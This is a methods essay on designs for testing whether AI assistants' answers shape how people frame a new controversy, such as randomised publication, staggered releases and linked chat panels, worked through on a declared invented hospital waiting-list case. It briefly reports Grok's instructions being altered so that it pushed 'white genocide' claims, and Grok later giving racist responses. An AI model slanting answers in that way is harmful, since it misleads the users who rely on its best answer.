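Random assignment removes the need to assume that the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), Thompson and Hanley had PhD students write 43 chemistry articles on topics that Wikipedia didn't cover. They published a random half in January 2015 and withheld the rest. In a separate analysis of about 18,000 new chemistry articles on Wikipedia, they found that journal papers tended to become more like an article after it appeared. But a scientific breakthrough can lead to both an article and more papers on the same topic, a form of common-source confounding that they call mutual causation.

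The experiment measured how closely the wording of papers in Elsevier's journals resembled each article before and after January 2015. Because the measure compares wording, it also required the text of the withheld articles.

| Wikipedia articles | Change in average similarity to journal papers |
|---|---|
| Published | +0.0075 percentage points |
| Withheld | −0.0255 percentage points |
| Difference | +0.033 percentage points |

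Similarity to the withheld articles fell because the topics and vocabulary of chemistry had changed. A before-and-after comparison of the published articles alone would have found less than a quarter of the effect. The difference looks tiny partly because most chemistry papers have little in common with any one article, and average similarity was about 1.5% to begin with. The effect was concentrated among the most similar papers. Thompson and Hanley estimate that each published article influenced about 250 papers to some extent, though this is a rough figure scaled up from one publisher.

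The experiment worked partly because many people read the articles, which averaged over 4,400 views a month. A second experiment with 45 econometrics articles attracted less than a thirtieth as many views per article and was too small to give a clear result. A test on a local dispute could fail for the same reason. The similarity measure also doesn't show whether a chemist adopted a Wikipedia article's framing or only its topic.

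King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, ran an experiment in which groups drawn from 48 mostly small American news outlets wrote articles on approved subjects and published them on randomly assigned dates. Over the following week, people wrote 13,166 additional Twitter posts about the broad policy areas the articles covered, an increase equal to about 63% of a normal day's posts.

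King (2019) explained in a lecture that an intervention in the media may affect everyone a researcher could use as a comparison. Randomising the intervention's dates helps, because researchers can then compare the same public at different times. However, the result concerns how much people discussed a subject, not how they framed it.

### Could researchers do this with assistants?

An equivalent experiment could have an assistant lead with fairness for some users who ask about the waiting list and with efficiency for others. But users talk to one another, so a frame could spread between the groups. Researchers could randomise towns or weeks instead of individual users. They would need many towns or weeks, because two towns provide only two units of comparison even if they have thousands of users.

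As in a smaller experiment on frames, the two sets of answers should recommend the same policy, and people should later give their views without an assistant. Researchers would also need records of who read which answers.

Only the company that runs an assistant could change its answers to ordinary users in this way. Outside researchers could build their own assistant for volunteers, or publish web pages for existing assistants to find, much as Thompson and Hanley added pages to Wikipedia. If they published pages, they would have to check that the assistants used them.

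Altering answers about a live moral issue raises a serious ethical objection. Someone who asks whether the sales are fair expects the assistant's best answer and has not agreed to receive one that favours a particular frame. If the experiment works, it could influence a decision about the hospital and affect patients who never took part. Telling people afterwards might not undo the effect, because in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, warnings given before or after writing did not reduce the shift in opinion.

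The Wikipedia experiment raised fewer concerns because it added information on subjects such as the synthesis of hydrastine, and the researchers needed to withhold the other articles only until the experiment ended. The press experiment is closer to the problem with assistants because it changed public discussion of national issues. A summary of the work by King and colleagues acknowledges that such experiments raise ethical issues.

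Companies already change their assistants' answers without asking users, and society could benefit from knowing the effects. This is a better reason to study changes that a company already plans to make than to introduce a slant. The company could release an update to randomly chosen users first and let independent researchers study the results. The researchers would need to know who had received it. Change.org tested its writing tool for 26 weeks before the full launch, but Corpus and colleagues had to exclude that period because they didn't know which users had access.

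Researchers could also randomise invitations to ask an assistant about the dispute, without changing its answers. Suppose 60% of invited people ask, compared with 20% of the others. Later, 34% of the invited group and 30% of the others use the efficiency frame. The invitation raised the share who asked by 40 percentage points and the share who used the frame by 4 points. Asking therefore raised use of the frame by an estimated 10 percentage points (4/40) among people who asked because of the invitation.

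This assumes that the invitation influences people only by leading them to ask an assistant. The invitation might also make them think harder about the hospital. To reduce this problem, researchers could invite the other group to look up the story without an assistant.

### Linking people's chats to their later writing

A linked panel follows the same people over time and combines the chats they donate with what they write or say before and after those chats. Researchers can see whether a person already framed an issue in terms of efficiency, what the assistant told them, and whether they later repeated what it said. Unlike a comparison of all users with all non-users, this design shows each person's exposure to the frame.

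The main assumption is that nothing else changed the person's framing in the meantime. This is often doubtful, because an article about the hospital could prompt both the question and the new frame. Donors may also differ from other users.

The study of petitions uses part of this design. Corpus and colleagues followed people who wrote petitions both before and after they had access to the tool, and found the same pattern among them as across the whole site. A change in who wrote petitions therefore can't explain the results. But the study did not link petitions to chat logs, and the tool may have written the later ones, so the results don't show what people had absorbed.

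Random variation in the assistant's answers could make a linked panel much more informative, because two people who ask the same question in the same hour may get different analogies. Researchers could put each donated question to the assistant many times on the same day to estimate how likely it was to mention kidney sales. They would then compare people who were equally likely to see that analogy, only some of whom saw it.

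Suppose 1,000 people each had a 20% chance of seeing the comparison with kidney sales, and 200 saw it. If 6% of those 200 later make the comparison themselves and 2% of the other 800 do, the difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.4. Since chance decided who saw the comparison, the groups should not differ systematically in their exposure to news coverage. But people would have to donate their chats within hours, before search results changed. The design would also fail if researchers could not reproduce the effect of the assistant's memory of earlier chats.

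### The designs compared

None of the examples in this table measured frames. Each shows either that a design can work for other outcomes or where it runs into difficulty.

| Design | Main assumption | What could break it | Example | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing distinctive features | Nobody used the feature before AI did | An older source that researchers missed | Shin and colleagues | Novelty and quality of Go moves |
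| Bans and outages | Both groups would otherwise have changed equally | Workarounds, other assistants, lasting habits | Gu and Spann | Number of hotel reviews |
| Staggered releases | Both groups would otherwise have changed equally | Different news coverage, second-hand uptake | Corpus and colleagues | Style, similarity and success of petitions |
| Model updates | The update is unrelated to the dispute | A response to public criticism, new users or tasks | Qiu and colleagues | Diversity of topics in users' messages |
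| Comparing assistants | Their users would otherwise have changed equally | People choosing an assistant that shares their views | Qiu and colleagues | Diversity of topics in users' messages |
| Randomised publication | Chance alone decides what appears, or when | Too few readers, spread between groups | Thompson and Hanley; King and colleagues | Wording of chemistry papers; number of posts |
| Linked panels | Nothing else changed the person's framing | News that prompts the question, unusual donors | Corpus and colleagues, without chat logs | Style and success of repeat writers' petitions |

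## How would one test a single new controversy from start to finish?

The waiting-list case can show how these methods fit together in one study. The whole case is invented, including the dates and percentages below. In this example, the story becomes a national controversy, because a local one would produce too few posts. Day 1 is when the newspaper publishes its first report.

### Week one

On day 2, researchers start an archived audit of three assistants, A, B and C. On the same schedule, they save press articles, the hospital's statement, and the first letters and posts. By day 5, they have a codebook for assigning each text one main frame, with a separate category for texts that contain too little information to code. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026), which codes posts about a correction system on the Chinese social network Weibo, excludes 24 of 291 posts for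 that reason.

The researchers also recruit a panel of people who have posted about the sales. Members report which assistants they have asked about the story and let the researchers follow their public posts. The researchers fix the groups at this stage because a later event could change who consults an assistant. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that politics came up more often in AI conversations once the winner of the 2024 US presidential election was known, and not only among American voters.

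Finally, they register their hypothesis as a rule, since they can't know whether an update is coming. If a frame's share of one assistant's answers moves by at least 20 percentage points and stays there for three days, while the other assistants and the press hold steady, they will compare that assistant's users with the rest of the panel. The comparison covers the two weeks before and after the change. The person who monitors the answers doesn't see the posts.

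Without such a rule, researchers could pick whichever frame happened to be rising. Three frames and three assistants allow nine comparisons. If these were independent and no assistant had influence, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 37% (1 − 0.95⁹). Researchers can still add analyses later if they label them as additions. Corpus and colleagues registered their tests of petitions' style and success, and reported that they had added their analysis of similarity.

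The plan also has to cover a second update during the study. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users react to new models, bases its before-and-after windows on the usual gaps between each company's releases. In this test, the researchers agree to end the second window early if any of the three assistants changes again.

They then write down what each explanation predicts if assistant A starts to favour a frame:

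| Explanation | Posts by A's users | Posts by others | Speech without an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Rise within days | Little change | Little change |
| Direct uptake | Rise over days or weeks | Little change | Rise among A's users |
| Second-hand uptake | Rise first | Rise later, mainly among people who read A's users | Rise in both groups, later among others |
| Common source | Rise | Similar rise at the same time | Similar rise in both groups |

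### Day 20

After an update on day 20, assistant A uses efficiency as the main frame in 50% of its answers about the sales, up from 20%. B and C don't change, and efficiency's share of press coverage stays at 30%.

Researchers can sometimes date a real change precisely. Gizmodo quotes a statement by xAI, the company behind Grok, that someone modified Grok's instructions on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. This incident would be a poor test of uptake because the scandal itself gave people a reason to post about the subject. A change that the public doesn't notice is more useful, but only frequent audits will catch it. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents several changes to Grok's instructions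 within one week.

After coding the posts without knowing who wrote them or when, the researchers find these shares for the efficiency frame:

| Group | Days 6–19 | Days 20–33 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's users | 26% | 34% | +8 points |
| Others | 25% | 28% | +3 points |
| Difference in changes | | | +5 points |

Subtracting the others' 3-point rise leaves 5 points that the update might explain.

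Each of the four shares has its own sampling error. With 600 independent posts behind each share, the 95% margin for the difference in changes is:

1.96 × √[(0.26 × 0.74 + 0.34 × 0.66 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.28 × 0.72) / 600] = 0.072

The interval therefore runs from about −2 to 12 points and includes zero. If each share were calculated from 4,000 posts, the margin would fall to 2.8 points and the interval would run from about 2 to 8. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, the researchers would need about 2,500 posts for each share, or 10,000 in all.

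Posts by the same person are not independent. If each group's 4,000 posts in each period came from 1,000 people who wrote four each, and posts by one person had a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth about 2,100 independent posts. The interval would then widen to between 1 and 9 points. (This treats the two periods as separate samples. Following the same people through both would recover some precision.)

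The researchers should also ask whether a 5-point effect is believable. The efficiency frame's share of A's answers rose by 30 points. If all of A's users read one new answer, reading an answer with the frame would have to make a person about 17 points more likely to use the frame (5 / 0.30). That is close to the shift in written opinions in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, which used a deliberately one-sided tool. If only a third of A's users read a new answer, the effect on each reader would have to be 50 points, which is hard to believe.

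Panel members may have little exposure to A. *Asking Grok* (2026), which analyses 169,137 public exchanges with Grok on X, found that most users prompted it only once. Most exchanges responded to existing posts, and the median request came about five hours after the thread began, by which time other people may have already framed the issue. The researchers should therefore ask panel members after day 33 whether they consulted A again.

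### What else could explain the 5 points?

A's users may have been moving towards efficiency arguments before the update, for example because they work in business. To check, the researchers pretend that the update came on day 13 and compare days 6–12 with days 13–19. The change among A's users should be about the same as the change among the others. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) used false dates in this way in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, a study of Reddit comments before and after ChatGPT's release. They moved the release three weeks, six months and a year earlier and found no polarising trend at those dates. The check is weaker in the waiting-list study because each half of the first window holds only about 2,000 posts per group. The margin is almost 4 points, so the researchers could miss an earlier drift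 between A's users and the others.

The mix of people who post may change too. If A's users who argued from fairness stopped posting after day 20, the efficiency framing's share of posts would rise even though nobody had adopted it. The researchers should therefore count the posts that use each framing as well as calculate its share, and repeat the analysis with only the people who posted in both periods. Corpus and colleagues did something similar with repeat petition writers. Second petitions were 39% longer than first ones among writers who gained access to the AI tool in between, and only 6–7% longer among those who had access for both petitions or for neither. But only about 6% of users wrote more than one petition, so such a check can exclude most of a sample.

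Assistant A may also have written the posts, but a detector is a poor way to find out, as the Reddit study shows. Wang and colleagues used an older OpenAI detector that gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human-written, although about three quarters of the study period came before ChatGPT's release. They then labelled the lowest-scoring 30% of comments as AI-assisted, so many comments would have received that label even if nobody had used AI.

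It would be better to have panel members explain their views in an unprepared phone call, once before day 20 and once after day 33. If A's users argue from efficiency more often in their posts but not on the phone, generated text is the likelier explanation. Calls are expensive, though, and 600 calls per group in each round would again leave a margin of about 7 points.

Suppose the hospital also launched a campaign about efficiency on day 20. Advertisements that reached both groups equally would cancel out in the subtraction, but campaigns now try to influence assistants as well as people. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver who arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, because chatbots didn't recognise the race. If A retrieved the hospital's new web pages before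 B and C did, the campaign could have changed A's answers through those pages and the posts through its advertisements.

To separate the campaign's effect from the update's, the researchers turn off A's web search and give it only pages saved on day 19. If about half of its answers still favour efficiency, the campaign's pages didn't cause the shift. The advertisements may still have reached more of A's users, so the researchers also compare the two groups in regions where the hospital didn't advertise.

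Reversing the update would provide one more check. Companies sometimes undo such changes, as xAI did after Grok gave racist responses, according to The Decoder (2025). If A's answers returned to 20% on day 40, an immediate fall in the posts would point to generated text, while a slower fall would point to uptake. If the gap had nothing to do with A, the reversal should not affect it.

### If the difference had been zero

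Suppose each share were based on 4,000 posts and both groups had risen by 3 points. The interval for the difference between the two rises would run from about −3 to 3 points, which would rule out an effect of more than about 3 points on A's users, relative to the others, within two weeks. With 600 posts per share, it would rule out only effects larger than about 7 points.

Corpus and colleagues report a null result. They estimated that access to the petition tool changed the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days by −2.5 percentage points (interval −6.4 to 1.3). This makes an improvement of more than 1.3 points unlikely, but it doesn't show that the tool did harm. The title of *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) is similarly careful, since "does not detectably reduce" leaves room for a small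 effect.

A zero also wouldn't rule out influence that all three assistants share. The subtraction could also hide an effect if efficiency arguments spread from A's users to the others. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) analyses this kind of spread with a mathematical model of how people in a network influence one another, and calls for a large user study on a real platform to measure it.

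### Three grades of conclusion

The lowest grade, "compatible with influence", applies when posts shift after an assistant's answers do, and in the same direction, but other explanations remain possible. The result with 600 posts gets this grade. So would a finding that A's answers helped predict the next day's posts, a pattern statisticians call Granger causality. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which looks for this pattern in the chats of people who experienced delusions while using chatbots, warns that an unobserved cause can also produce it.

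The grade "amplification likely" requires an interval that excludes zero and a result that still holds after the checks on users, the campaign and generated text. The result with 4,000 posts could reach this grade if A's users also argued from efficiency more often on the phone. If the rise appeared only in posts, the researchers could say that A probably changed what people published, but they couldn't call it uptake.

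The efficiency frame can't be rated "origination shown", because the hospital's statement used it on day 1. The label "queue trading" could be, but the researchers would have to find it in A's answers before it appeared in any human text, and then hear A's users say it in the phone calls. They would also have to show that people who happened to see the label in their answers used it more than people who asked similar questions and didn't see it. Even then, the finding would apply only to the label, not to the argument that trading places is efficient.

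### The closest published studies

No published study seems to have traced the framings of a new controversy from AI assistants' archived answers to posts by users of different assistants, though several have done parts of this.

The study by Wang and colleagues is the closest in subject. It uses 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum and compares the months around ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. After the release, comments by liberal authors became more liberal and comments by conservative authors more conservative, each by about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Wang and colleagues say this is enough to move a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

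But they had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so other changes in the winter of 2022–23 could have contributed. Their scale is based on phrases that Democrats or Republicans in Congress favour, such as "gun violence" and "gas prices", so a change of topic could look like a change of position. They attribute the polarisation mainly to AI-assisted replies that echoed the posts they answered, which would make it an effect of generated text. Hostility also fell in comments they classed as human-written, which might indicate uptake, but that classification depends on the same unreliable detector.

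The Weibo study coded frames in a single dispute. Fairness and transparency was the main frame in 7.1% of 170 posts before a policy change in May 2025 and in 18.6% of 97 posts afterwards. The 11.5-point rise exceeds its margin of error of about 9 points, but there was no comparison group, and the paper does not claim that the policy caused the rise. The study also concerns a platform's policy rather than an assistant's answers.

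*Large Language Lovers* (2026) compares Reddit posts about AI companions from before and after OpenAI released GPT-5. Reactions to model changes jumped after the release, and posts sharing creative work fell. The paper treats the jump as a sign that the update probably caused the other changes too. That inference is weak, because people would discuss a prominent release whether or not it changed anything else they wrote about.

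An experiment with a chatbot called DebunkBot shows that researchers can randomise conversations while a story is still new. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, they recruited 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some discussed their theory with the chatbot, some read a fact sheet about the event, and the rest talked to an AI about cats and dogs. The fact sheet helps to separate the effect of the conversation from that of information people could have found elsewhere. In the waiting-list case, the newspaper's report could serve as the fact sheet, and the outcome would be the frames people used a week later instead of their belief in a conspiracy.
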